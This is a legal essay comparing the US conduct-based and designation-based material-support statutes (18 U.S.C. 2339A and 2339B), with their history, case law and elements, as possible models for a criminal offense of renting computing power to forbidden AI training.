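# Conduct-Based and Designation-Based Material-Support Offenses as Models for a Crime of Supplying Compute

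## What are the two kinds of material-support offense, and why compare them for compute?

US criminal law punishes people who help terrorists as well as terrorists themselves, mainly through two statutes on "material support". Either could be the model for a new crime of supplying computing power to forbidden AI development. Suppose a data center operator rents 1,000 AI chips to a developer that is legally barred from training a large model, and the developer says it will use them only to run a customer-service chatbot. Under an offense modeled on 18 U.S.C. 2339A, a jury would have to decide whether the operator knew or intended that the chips would be used for the forbidden training. Under one modeled on 18 U.S.C. 2339B, the jury would decide whether the operator knew that the developer was on an official list, or knew the facts that justify listing. It would be no defense that the chips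 were meant only for a chatbot.

Section 2339A is a conduct-based offense, which ties the supplier's guilt to a particular crime that the support will serve, called the predicate offense. Section 2339B is a designation-based offense, which ties guilt to the recipient, normally a foreign terrorist organization (FTO), a foreign group that the US Secretary of State has formally designated. The two differ most when the customer is honest about how it will use the support. Suppose an operator rents chips to a listed developer that says it will run a chatbot on them and does so. The operator commits no crime under the conduct-based version, but it commits a felony under the designation-based version if it knew the developer was listed.

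Suppliers matter because large AI models need a great deal of compute, the processing capacity that trains or runs AI systems, and many developers rent it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that the firms renting it out should have legal obligations, much as airlines must check passengers and banks must watch for illicit money. The duties it proposes are regulatory, such as keeping records and cutting off customers who break the rules. A criminal offense would go further, and it would have to specify what the seller of an ordinary, useful thing must know before the sale becomes a crime. Prosecutors and courts have worked on that question under the material-support statutes for three decades. *Terrorist Material Support* (Doyle, 2023), an overview for the Congressional Research Service, points out that some of the support these statutes cover, such as lodging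 and training, is traditionally lawful to provide, while some, such as false documents, is not. Renting out chips is ordinarily lawful, as providing lodging is.

### How Congress came to pass two statutes

Congress first considered a designation-based offense, but several bills to create one failed. *Testimony of Robert Chesney* (2004), written for the Senate Judiciary Committee, traces the idea to 1982, after revelations about Edwin Wilson, a former CIA employee involved in exporting explosives to Libya. A bill that year would have made it a crime to give military or intelligence assistance to Libya, or to any other foreign government or terrorist group that the President designated. It died in committee. A 1984 version would have let the Secretary of State make the designations, and members of Congress pressed the Secretary, George Shultz, on how he would distinguish Afghan rebels and Nicaraguan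 contras from Salvadoran rebels. The Washington Post complained that the bill gave him too much discretion and defined support too vaguely. One of the bill's Senate sponsors decided that it was too loosely drafted, but the next year he introduced a nearly identical bill, which also died.

In 1991 Senator Joseph Biden proposed a bill to punish anyone who gave money, weapons, equipment or personnel knowing that the recipient intended to use them in connection with terrorism. The recipient did not have to be on a list of designated groups. The bill failed, but Congress returned to the subject after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and enacted section 2339A in September 1994 as a small part of a large crime act. The new offense covered support to any recipient, provided the supplier knew or intended that it would be used for one of more than two dozen specified crimes.

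Chesney reports that critics soon complained that section 2339A was of little use against donors to groups that did both charitable and violent work. Suppose a donor in Chicago sent money to a foreign group that ran clinics and also planted bombs. To convict the donor, the government would have to prove that the donor knew or intended that the money would help with a listed crime, and the donor could answer that it was for the clinics.

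It is less clear how much the early record counts against conduct-based offenses in general, because the 1994 text had a second handicap, which was that it limited investigations. *Send Me Your Money*, a 1998 comment in the Houston Journal of International Law, explains that agents could open a case only when facts reasonably indicated a knowing or intentional violation of federal criminal law. They could not base a case on activity protected by the First Amendment, which the text expressly said included financial support for a group's nonviolent goals. The comment attributes the lack of enforcement to these limits. Congress repealed them in 1996, so section 2339A was tested in its original form for less than two years, while investigations were restricted.

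In January 1995 President Bill Clinton started his own list with an executive order that named twelve organizations as threats to the Middle East peace process, blocked their property in the United States and barred Americans from dealing with them, even through humanitarian gifts. By March the order had frozen about $800,000. One later freeze, of an account belonging to the Israeli extremist group Kahane Chai, came to $203. According to the same 1998 comment, FBI officials and outside analysts thought the order had largely failed to stop the fundraising.

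Section 2339B followed in April 1996, in an act Congress passed after the Oklahoma City bombing. The offense covers only support to foreign organizations, so it would not have applied to the Americans who carried out that bombing. Section 2339B uses the existing definition of material support but does not require proof of a link to any particular crime. Congress explained in a formal finding, printed beneath the section in the U.S. Code, that foreign groups that engage in terrorism are "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution helps that conduct. The House committee argued that money is fungible, so a gift for a group's lawful work frees the group's own money for violence. Chesney describes the result as an embargo like those the government had long been able to place on hostile states, but applied to organizations.

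An embargo of this sort has no effect until the government lists the organizations it covers. *Material Support* (Breinholt 2016), a Justice Department lawyer's account of the statute's first twenty years, dates its full operation to October 8, 1997, almost eighteen months after enactment, when Secretary of State Madeleine Albright announced the first 29 organizations. Only a handful of prosecutions followed before September 11, 2001, but more than 300 people had been charged with material-support crimes by 2016. Breinholt attributes much of the rise to changes other than the list. New rules let intelligence agents share files with prosecutors, and a judge accepted that a recruit who offers himself to a group is providing it with "personnel".

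### What counts as support

Both offenses use the same definition of "material support or resources". The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines the term as "any property, tangible or intangible, or service" and gives examples, including currency, financial services, lodging, training, expert advice or assistance, communications equipment, facilities, weapons, personnel and transportation. It excludes medicine and religious materials.

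Rented compute appears to fall squarely within these words, though this is an inference from the text, not a court's holding. A chip is tangible property, and access to a chip in somebody else's building is a service. Prepaid cloud credits are probably intangible property, and an engineer who helps a customer get its training software running is giving expert assistance. Payment makes no difference, since neither section exempts a sale at the market price. Doyle explains that "whoever", the word that opens both offenses, ordinarily includes corporations, and that federal law generally holds a corporation liable for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit.

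Before 2004, the definition of material support consisted of a list that ended with "other physical assets". A cloud firm that kept every chip in its own racks could have argued that it had handed over no asset, though "facilities" might have covered it anyway. In 2004 Congress rewrote the definition so that the listed items are only examples of a general category, which made that argument much weaker.

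The exceptions would not cover much compute either. Computing time is not medicine, probably not even when a hospital uses it to read scans. The 1994 version was broader, at least on paper, because it exempted humanitarian assistance to people not directly involved in the crimes. Congress replaced that with the present wording in 1996. The drafters of a compute offense would also have to choose whether to exempt certain harmless uses or only certain kinds of goods. It is hard to see what exempting kinds of goods would mean for chips, which are the same goods whatever they run.

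A definition this broad barely separates dangerous supply from harmless supply. A student who rents one chip for an afternoon receives a "service", as does the developer with 1,000 chips. Terrorism law distinguishes between cases by what the supplier knew and who the recipient was. A compute statute could also distinguish by quantity.

### GPU-hours and the firms that sell them

The quantity of compute is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one AI chip for one hour. (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, a type of chip first built to draw images and later found to suit AI.) If the developer in the example keeps its 1,000 chips busy for a 30-day month, it uses 720,000 GPU-hours, the same number as if it ran 30,000 chips for one day.

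A GPU-hour measures chip time, not work done, so an hour on a new chip may provide several times the computation of an hour on an old one. It also doesn't show what the chips were used for. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting it against large amounts of data, while running it means using the finished model, for example to answer customers. Both consume GPU-hours, and many chips can do either. An invoice for 720,000 GPU-hours therefore doesn't show whether the developer's story about the chatbot is true.

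Several firms may stand between the factory and the developer. A chip seller usually transfers hardware once and then has little control over it. A data center operator supplies the building, electricity and cooling, and often owns the machines. A cloud firm rents out access to chips over a network and can normally end that access. A reseller buys capacity from a cloud firm and sells it on in smaller or more convenient portions, so the firm running the hardware may never deal with the final user. One company can fill several of these roles.

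A compute provider is a firm that gives customers access to AI chips it owns, operates or resells. The term covers cloud firms, resellers and most data center operators, but not chip sellers or landlords who let only floor space and power to customers with their own machines. Chip sellers and these landlords still supply "property" or a "service" under the terrorism statutes, so a compute offense that copied the definition in those statutes would reach beyond compute providers unless its drafters said otherwise. It also seems sensible to follow Heim and colleagues in excluding businesses that sell access to a ready-made AI model, because their customers do not control what the hardware does.

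Advanced models run in data centers that house tens of thousands of AI chips, and Heim and colleagues attribute the rental market to the large upfront cost of building them. The biggest providers, called hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Some AI developers, however, own their data centers or belong to the same corporate group as a hyperscaler, and a supply offense fits them badly. A company that trains a forbidden model on its own chips has provided nothing to anyone, so the ban on the training itself would have to cover it. If the chips belong to a sister company, the drafters would need to decide whether a transfer inside the group counts as supply. Heim and colleagues want their proposed duties to cover internal provision so that a developer cannot escape them by relabeling its own use.

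### The rule that has to come first

Both kinds of compute offense presuppose a law that forbids some AI training. A conduct-based offense needs a predicate offense, most naturally an unauthorized training run, which means training an AI model without the permission that a statute or international agreement requires. A designation-based offense needs an official with the power to list developers and a standard for listing them, and that standard would presumably refer to forbidden training too.

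US federal law had no such criminal ban in November 2026. The nearest thing was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report published in Fortune that day, describes a permanent ban on AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, and a pause on the most advanced development until a new federal department writes safety rules. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. Twenty years is also the ordinary maximum under section 2339B.

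The proposal was still a bill on November 19, when Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) attacked it for covering AI systems already in use. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, though Casar has said that a narrower bill against AI that improves itself should be a priority in the next Congress. The criminal codes of US states and other countries would need a separate check.

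Even if the bill passed, it might not apply to most suppliers of compute. According to Reason, it would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a covered system, and its criminal penalties would extend to reckless violations. That list does not include renting out chips. A cloud firm that gave a developer computing credits in return for shares might count as a funder, but one that sent a monthly bill probably would not. The bill also defines covered systems by traits such as the ability to automate AI research, which may appear only after much of the training is over. A data center operator deciding before training whether to rent out 1,000 chips would have no finished system to examine.

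## What must be proved under section 2339A, and how does it differ from aiding and abetting?

Under section 2339A, prosecutors must prove that the defendant provided or concealed material support, and that he knew or intended that someone would use it to prepare for or carry out a listed crime. They do not have to prove that he wanted the crime to succeed, or that anyone committed it. Aiding and abetting generally requires proof of both, so it is much harder to use against a firm that sells a general-purpose service and doesn't care what its customers do with it.

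### The elements

Congress did not define "provides" in section 2339A. Doyle finds that at least two lower courts gave the word its dictionary meaning, roughly to supply something, which would cover renting out chips for a monthly fee. The section does not specify a recipient, so a supplier can be guilty without ever dealing with the criminal. A chip seller, a reseller and a cloud firm in the same chain could all be guilty, or only one of them, depending on what each knew.

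A person can also commit the offense by concealing or disguising the nature, location, source or ownership of support. Doyle thinks Congress aimed this provision at go-betweens and suspects that it is now redundant, because prosecutors seem to have used it only against people they also accused of providing support. The provision might be more useful in the compute market, where a broker could rent chips under its own name for a developer that no cloud firm would knowingly serve. But the statute does not list the user's identity among the things a person may not conceal, so a drafter who wanted to be sure of covering the broker would have to add it.

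The predicate offenses range from destroying aircraft and bombing federal property to genocide and recruiting child soldiers. The list also cross-references almost all the offenses that federal law classes as crimes of terrorism, but Doyle notes that a predicate need not be committed for a terrorist purpose. Some predicates already bear on compute, including biological-weapons offenses and, through the cross-reference, some ways of damaging computers. A cloud firm that rented chips to a customer knowing that he would use them to develop an illegal biological weapon would seem to violate section 2339A, although this is a reading of the text that no court has adopted. Training a model is not itself a predicate offense.

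Since 2001 the section has also covered attempts and conspiracies, with the same penalties as the completed offense. An attempt requires intent to commit the offense and a substantial step toward it. A defendant can be convicted of attempt even if success was impossible, for example because the supposed terrorist was an undercover agent. A conspiracy is complete once the parties agree to provide the support, before anyone delivers anything.

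The maximum prison term is 15 years, or life if someone dies as a result. Fines can reach $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organization, or twice the gain or loss from the offense. That alternative could matter a good deal to a compute provider, because a $500,000 fine might leave the sale profitable. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the 720,000 GPU-hours in the chatbot example would bring in $1.44 million.

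### Why courts read knowledge into "provides"

Section 2339B punishes whoever "knowingly provides" support, whereas section 2339A uses only "provides". Read literally, "provides" alone might cover people who do not realize they are supplying anything, such as a cloud firm whose chips a thief is using through a stolen account.

Doyle expects courts to reject that reading. In *Staples v. United States*, a 1994 case about an unregistered machine gun, the Supreme Court presumed that defendants must know the facts that make their conduct illegal, and a severe penalty for otherwise lawful conduct strengthened the presumption. Fifteen years is severe, and much of the support is ordinarily lawful to give. Doyle puts more weight on the logical point that people cannot know or intend that a criminal will use their support without knowing that they are giving it.

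Under section 2339A, a supplier must know the relevant facts but generally need not know the law. A supplier who knows that his customer is planning a bombing cannot defend himself by saying he had never heard of the statute.

### How much the supplier must know about the crime

Lynne Stewart was a defense lawyer for Omar Abdel Rahman, an imprisoned Egyptian cleric whose followers in the group al-Gama'a were observing a cease-fire. She had signed statements promising not to pass on his messages, but she and a translator, Mohammed Yousry, helped smuggle messages in and out of the prison. She also confirmed to the press that the cleric no longer supported the cease-fire. Prosecutors argued that the two had supplied the cleric himself as "personnel" to a murder conspiracy.

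In *United States v. Stewart* (2009), the federal appeals court in New York upheld Stewart's and Yousry's convictions under section 2339A. It held that the required mental state covers both the support and its purpose, so the defendants had to know or intend that the support would serve "specific violent crimes". The court accepted that the evidence may not have shown any particular plan of action, but found it sufficient because a jury could find a concrete aim of murdering people abroad. The government also did not have to prove that Stewart or Yousry had joined the murder conspiracy. The same court's 2012 decision, also called *United States v. Stewart*, concerned Stewart's ten-year sentence for this and her other offenses.

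The knowledge requirement is also why the charges survived a constitutional challenge. Prosecutors had first charged the defendants under section 2339B, and the trial judge dismissed those counts because the statute was too vague as applied to their conduct. The appeals court rejected the same vagueness objection to the section 2339A counts. Under that section, a jury could convict only people who knew or intended that their support would be used for a crime, and such people have fair warning. A compute offense with the same knowledge requirement would have the same protection, which matters when support is defined so broadly.

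The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Jayyousi* (2011) involved both relief work and support for fighting. Kifah Jayyousi ran a charity that sent medicine, shoes and sleeping bags to Chechnya, and he also oversaw the purchase of satellite phones and encrypted radios. A co-defendant, Jose Padilla, had offered himself as a recruit at a training camp. The defendants argued that they had given only humanitarian aid to oppressed Muslims. The court held that prosecutors had to show that Jayyousi and Padilla knew they were supporting fighters who engaged in murder, maiming or kidnapping, but not that either man had personally committed violence.

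Proving that took a four-month trial and a great deal of evidence. Investigators had picked out about 700 pertinent calls from 150,000. In the calls, the men used "football" as code for jihad and "sneakers" as code for support. Such evidence would be hard to replace if a supplier had said little and kept ordinary business records.

Tarek Mehanna's case went further in one respect, because he never succeeded in supporting anyone. In 2004, aged 21, he flew from Boston to the Middle East and spent a week in Yemen looking for a terrorist training camp. He learned that the camps were gone and went home. In *United States v. Mehanna* (2013), the First Circuit upheld his convictions for, among other things, attempting to provide himself as a recruit while knowing or intending that this would serve a conspiracy to kill people abroad. Mehanna said he had gone to study, but the jury was entitled to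 disbelieve him, given what he had told his friends, the cover stories they prepared and their use of "culinary school" as code for terrorist training.

Under these decisions, the supplier must know what sort of crime the support is for, but need not know the date, the place or the victim. This rule may not carry over to compute. All three prosecutions relied on a predicate offense of conspiring to murder or otherwise harm people abroad, which people can commit before they have settled any details. An unauthorized training run, by contrast, is an act that a developer carries out. Judges might therefore require proof that the provider knew of a particular planned run, not just that the developer tended to ignore the rules.

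In June 2004, a federal jury acquitted Sami Al-Hussayen, a Saudi doctoral student in computer science at the University of Idaho, of all the terrorism charges against him and deadlocked on several immigration and false-statement charges. Al-Hussayen ran websites for Islamic organizations, and prosecutors had charged him under both material-support sections, on the theory that his work as a webmaster helped others recruit and raise money for violence abroad. Juries do not give reasons, and his defense also drew on freedom of speech, so the verdict does not settle anything about web hosting in general. I expect a cloud firm's lawyers to cite it anyway, since it suggests that jurors may hesitate to treat the person who keeps a system running as a knowing supporter of whatever its users are planning.

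### When the planned crime never takes place

A supplier can violate section 2339A even if nobody commits the predicate offense. The Eleventh Circuit explained why in *United States v. Hassoun* (2007), an earlier appeal in the Padilla case about whether the three main counts punished the same offense more than once. In the passage that Doyle quotes, the court pointed out that the section covers support given "in preparation for" a predicate offense. Prosecutors therefore have to prove that the defendants gave support knowing it was to be used in preparing for that offense, but they do not have to prove every element of the offense itself.

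Under the federal aiding and abetting statute, 18 U.S.C. 2, a person who helps someone commit a federal crime faces the same punishment as the one who commits it, but only if someone does commit it. If the data center operator rents out its 1,000 chips knowing that the developer plans a forbidden training run, and officials shut the machines down the night before, the operator has not aided a completed run. Prosecutors might argue that it aided an attempt, if the ban covered attempts and the developer had gone far enough. They would not need that argument under a conduct-based supply offense, because the operator's crime was complete when it provided the chips.

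When accomplice law applies, it can carry a harsher sentence than section 2339A. Someone who aids a conspiracy to murder people abroad can receive a life sentence, whereas the maximum under section 2339A is normally 15 years.

### Sellers of lawful goods in accomplice law

The required state of mind also differs. Under the classic formula, which Doyle quotes from a 1949 Supreme Court case, an accomplice takes part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about", which does not describe most sellers, since they want only to be paid.

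The Supreme Court dealt with such sellers in two criminal conspiracy cases. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the defendants had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with makers of illegal liquor. The Court held that a seller does not join a conspiracy he knows nothing about merely by supplying an illegal distiller, even if the sale helps the conspiracy. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company that had sold morphine to a small-town doctor. He was ordering 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, when an ordinary practice might need 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The company had encouraged bulk orders, and federal narcotics officials had warned it about its sales. Morphine was a restricted drug, and a jury could infer from the quantities and the sales methods that the company both knew of the illegal resale and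 meant to promote it.

Like sugar, compute has many lawful uses, but a very large order can be revealing, as it was with morphine. If a law required a permit for the largest training runs, large blocks of compute might come to look like a restricted good.

*Rosemond v. United States* (2014) concerned a drug deal at which somebody fired a gun. The Court held that a person is guilty of aiding an armed drug crime only if he knew in advance that a confederate would be armed, early enough to have a realistic chance to walk away. For an active participant, that knowledge is enough to show intent. The Court expressly left open the case of a gun-store owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the buyer will use the gun. A compute provider that charges a forbidden developer its normal rates looks much more like the store owner than like a participant in the drug deal.

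Prosecutors have had mixed results against companies in roughly this position. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide to criminal liability for AI companies, compares the website Backpage with the delivery firm FedEx. Backpage's staff edited prostitution advertisements to hide what they offered and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more. According to its 2014 indictment, FedEx kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings, even after it learned of arrests. The Justice Department dropped that case four days into the trial without saying why. The judge had reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx knew of the illegal drugs and intended their illegal distribution.

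Just Security concludes that knowledge combined with indifference is generally not enough for accomplice liability, and that prosecutors need evidence of purposeful help, such as a service tailored to the crime. The two cases support this only loosely, because the Backpage convictions came under a statute with its own intent requirement and the other case was dropped, so it sets no precedent. The conclusion does match the Justice Department's stated policy, though a later official could change that policy. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's Criminal Division, told a digital-assets audience that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse of those tools.

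### Three civil cases about general-purpose products

The Supreme Court has recently decided three cases about suppliers whose customers did harm with ordinary products and services. All three were civil suits, and none interpreted section 2339A, but they show how reluctant the Court is to treat a supplier's knowledge of the harm as participation in it.

The earliest case arose from an ISIS attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) explains that the family of a man killed there sued under a provision that makes anyone who aids and abets international terrorism, "by knowingly providing substantial assistance", liable to American victims. The family alleged that ISIS used the defendants' social media platforms and that the companies did little to prevent it. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable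 for Terrorism* reports that the justices unanimously found this insufficient, because the law requires conscious and culpable participation. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the justices faulted the appeals court for focusing on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS rather than on whether the companies had culpably associated themselves with the attack. They left open the possibility of liability in future cases, such as when a supplier provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells a terrorist group especially dangerous goods.

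In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued American gun makers for aiding illegal sales by dealers who supplied drug cartels. The Court ruled unanimously that Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers assisted, the makers sold mostly through independent distributors, and their failure to cut off suspect dealers showed at most indifference.

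*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) is the closest of the three cases to cloud computing. Cox, an internet provider, kept serving subscribers after record companies repeatedly notified it that the subscribers' accounts were being used to copy music illegally. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. It held that a service provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, which a plaintiff can show by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Cox's knowledge that some customers would keep infringing was not enough to make it liable.

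If courts applied the same approach to forbidden AI training, a cloud firm that rented chips on standard terms would probably escape accomplice liability even if it knew what the customer was doing. Section 2339A avoids this result because Congress wrote "knowing or intending", which makes knowledge sufficient. Congress could do the same in a compute statute.

### Willful blindness

A knowledge requirement gives suppliers a reason to avoid finding things out. Courts respond with the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The Supreme Court set out its modern form in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case that drew on criminal law. A company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that the defendant must both believe there is a high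 probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough.

If an operator's engineer reports that a supposed chatbot customer is almost certainly training a huge model, and the manager believes the report but orders the engineer to stop looking and delete the logs, a jury could treat the manager as knowing. An operator that has never monitored any customer's work is much safer, because it has no belief about this customer to avoid confirming and it adopted its policy before any suspicion arose. The doctrine's effect would therefore depend on what operators can observe in the normal course of business.

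### A compute version

A conduct-based compute offense could keep most of the structure of section 2339A. Its core might read:

> It is an offense to provide compute, or to conceal or disguise its source, location, ownership or user, knowing or intending that any person will use it to prepare for or carry out an unauthorized training run, and knowing that the run is unauthorized. It is also an offense to attempt or conspire to do so.

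The predicate would need far more care than the rest. Everyone recognizes murder and bombing as crimes, but a training run would be unlawful only because of its size, its purpose or the lack of a permit. Congress would have to define which runs need permission, who grants it and when several stages of training count as one run. It would also have to decide whether the predicate covers runs in other countries. Section 2339A has no provision on conduct abroad, and Doyle concludes that it reaches overseas as far as its predicates do.

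Suppose a run needs a permit if it exceeds 10^26 total operations, and each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second. The 1,000 chips in the example would perform about 10^24 operations in a 30-day month, or 1 percent of the threshold. A developer could therefore spread a forbidden run across about a hundred such operators. Section 2339A sets no minimum share of the support, so under a compute statute that copied it, each operator that knew about the whole run would be guilty. An operator would not be guilty if it believed its month of chip time was the entire project.

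The draft also requires knowledge that the run is unauthorized, a requirement section 2339A does not need to spell out for murder. Without it, a provider that believed its customer had a permit might face prison over a mistake about paperwork. In *Liparota v. United States* (1985), which concerned a law against the unauthorized use of food stamps, the Supreme Court required proof that the defendant knew his conduct was unauthorized. Writing the requirement into the text would avoid a dispute over whether courts should read the new law the same way. It would also make convictions harder to get, because a developer could show its provider a forged permit.

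When the provider learns of the customer's purpose matters more for rented compute than for most other kinds of support. What a chip seller learns after the sale does not change what it knew at the time, but a cloud firm provides its service hour by hour. If the operator discovers on day 10 what the customer is training and leaves the chips running until day 30, it has arguably provided the last 480,000 GPU-hours knowingly. The statute should explicitly cover service that continues after such a discovery, and should probably give providers a short period to investigate and cut off the customer.

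Compared with accomplice law, the new offense would mainly extend liability to suppliers who know about the forbidden training run but don't care about it. It would also let prosecutors act before the run began, which is an advantage if the ban is meant to prevent the model from being finished.

A compute offense modeled on section 2339A would leave a good deal of supply unpunished. Renting out machines that are used only to run a chatbot would stay lawful, whatever the developer was doing on other machines. An operator would also commit no crime if it had doubts about a customer, decided they were probably unfounded and supplied the compute anyway. Congress used a lower standard in section 2339, which punishes people who harbor someone they know, or have "reasonable grounds to believe", has committed or is about to commit certain terrorist crimes, with a maximum sentence of ten years. With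 that wording, a compute offense could reach the operator that dismissed its doubts. It could also send a manager to prison for misjudging a customer, and providers would have good reason to turn away small or unfamiliar developers whose work was legal.

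## What must be proved under section 2339B, and how does an organization come to be designated?

Under section 2339B, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly provided material support to a designated foreign terrorist organization and knew either that the group was designated or that it engages, or has engaged, in terrorism or terrorist activity. They don't have to prove that he knew of a planned attack.

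### The elements

Under the U.S. Code's *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, a supplier must know either that the group is listed or that it has a violent record. People often shorten the offense to knowing support for a listed group, which leaves out the second kind of knowledge. A data center operator that has never looked at the list is guilty if it rents chips to a listed group that it knows has bombed a market. An operator that knows the group is listed is guilty even if it thinks the listing was a mistake.

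The defendant must also know that he is providing something to the organization, which Doyle treats as a separate element. This matters when a group buys through a front company. An operator that believes it is renting chips to a travel agency doesn't know that it is supplying the terrorist group behind the agency, even if it has read a lot about that group.

I think a group must be on the list for section 2339B to apply, though this is not obvious. The section defines a terrorist organization as one designated under the immigration laws, and the designation statute makes a listing effective for section 2339B only when the Secretary of State publishes it. Doyle suggests in one passage that listing is not required, describing groups that the defendant knew to be engaged in terrorism as a second class of forbidden recipient. On my reading, the government must always show that the group was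 on the list at the time, and the statute's alternatives concern only what the defendant knew. Prosecutors would need section 2339A to charge someone who supported an unlisted group of bombers.

"Terrorism" here means premeditated, politically motivated violence against noncombatants by subnational groups or clandestine agents. "Terrorist activity" covers a longer list of unlawful acts, including hijacking, assassination and taking hostages to coerce someone. Because the statute covers an organization that "has engaged" in either, a supplier who knows that a designated group used to carry out bombings has the required knowledge even if he believes the group has stopped.

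The maximum prison term under section 2339B is 20 years, or life if anyone dies as a result. Congress set it at 10 years in 1996 and raised it to 15 in 2001 and 20 in 2015. The maximum under section 2339A is still 15, so section 2339B carries the longer sentence even though it requires less proof of a connection to violence. For a first offender, the range under the federal sentencing guidelines is 63 to 78 months before adjustments, but an adjustment for terrorism can raise it to between 210 and 262 months.

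Separate counts can take the total much higher. *The Material Support Prosecution and Foreign Policy* (Said, 2011) describes how five officers of the Holy Land Foundation, a Muslim charity in Texas, received sentences of 15 to 65 years for violating section 2339B and related crimes. The government conceded that none of them was connected to an act of violence and that the charity had delivered genuine aid. The aid went to lawfully operating local charitable committees in the West Bank and Gaza. Prosecutors argued that the Palestinian group Hamas, a listed organization, controlled the committees and used the aid to win popular support. A designation-based offense can therefore reach supply to a body with a different name and a lawful function, if prosecutors can prove that a listed organization controls it and that the supplier knew this.

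The section also applies abroad, covering Americans anywhere and foreigners whom the authorities bring to the United States or find there after the offense. The Attorney General can sue for an injunction against a violation that is under way or about to begin. That power would be useful in a compute statute, because a court could stop a rental before most of the GPU-hours were used.

### The attempt to require specific intent

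Until December 2004, section 2339B punished anyone who "knowingly provides" support to a foreign terrorist organization but did not specify what the person had to know. That question came up in the prosecution of Sami Al-Arian, a professor at the University of South Florida. The government accused him and seven others of running fundraising and other work in the United States for Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a designated group known for suicide bombings.

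In March 2004 the trial court in *United States v. Al-Arian* held that the government had to prove more than the defendant's knowledge of the group's listing or record. It also had to prove that he "knew (had a specific intent)" that his support would further the group's illegal activities. Without that requirement, the court thought, a New York cab driver could be guilty of a crime for taking a man to the United Nations, and a hotel clerk for giving him a room, if they knew that he belonged to a listed group.

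In August, the judge denied the government's request for reconsideration. Moody (2004), in *United States v. Al-Arian*, set out three possible readings of "knowingly". Under the first, a defendant must know only that he was providing something the statute defines as material support. Under the second, he must also know that the recipient was listed or had engaged in the kind of activity that leads to listing. Under the third, he must also know that the recipient "could or would" use the support to further its illegal activities. The government conceded that the first reading was too harsh and argued for the second, but the judge kept the third.

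Moody's main reason was the principle of personal guilt, which the Supreme Court set out in *Scales v. United States* (1961), a case about membership in the Communist Party. Under that principle, if the state justifies punishing someone by his connection to other people's crimes, that connection must be substantial. Moody gave the example of a member of a listed group who opposes its violence. The member picks up a fellow member from the airport and lets him stay at his house, not knowing that the guest has come to raise money for weapons. Under the government's reading, the host has provided transportation and lodging, and he could face life in prison if the money leads to a death.

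The judge's test was less demanding than the phrase "specific intent" suggests. In March the court had said that a jury could often infer the intent from the nature of the support, for example when a defendant gave weapons, or gave money to a group he knew was still committing crimes, because the group could spend the money on anything. The August wording was looser still, since "could" is true of almost any useful support. A jury might compare an operator that rented chips to a listed group for a chatbot to the cab driver, if it saw computing time as a service used up on the spot, or to the donor, if it saw computing time as similar to money.

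Congress settled the matter on December 17, 2004, by adding the sentence that now lists the alternative kinds of knowledge. In substance, it adopted the reading the government had urged Moody to accept. The Congressional Research Service's *Material Support of Terrorists and Foreign Terrorist Organizations* calls this a more explicit knowledge requirement. The amendment protected a donor who did not know what sort of group he was supporting, but it did not require intent to further the group's crimes. Congress made the change permanent in 2006, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that prosecutors need not prove such intent.

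In December 2005 a jury acquitted Al-Arian of conspiring to murder people abroad and of several other charges, including three counts of providing material support. It deadlocked on the rest, and he later pleaded guilty to a single conspiracy count. The acquittals don't show how much the judge's reading mattered, because the material-support counts were only part of a very large case.

### How the Secretary of State lists a group

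Since guilt under section 2339B depends on the list, much of the government's power lies in the procedure for adding names to it. Under 8 U.S.C. 1189, as printed in the U.S. Code, the Secretary of State must make three findings:

- The organization is foreign.
- It engages in terrorist activity or terrorism, or retains the capability and intent to do so.
- Its terrorist activity or terrorism threatens the security of US nationals or the national security of the United States.

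The Secretary consults the Treasury Secretary and the Attorney General and compiles an administrative record, which may include classified evidence. Seven days before designating a group, the Secretary sends congressional leaders and the relevant committees a classified notice with the findings and the facts behind them. As soon as that notice goes out, the Treasury may order US financial institutions to block the group's assets, so the group can lose access to its money before it learns that it will be designated. The Secretary then publishes the designation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and from that day support for the group can be a crime under section 2339B. Congress can cancel a designation only by passing an act.

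The organization has 30 days from the designation's publication to seek judicial review, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear the case. The court works from the Secretary's record, plus any classified material that the government shows to the judges but not to the organization. It can set the designation aside if, for example, it is arbitrary, violates the Constitution or lacks substantial support in the evidence. The designation stays in force while the court reviews it.

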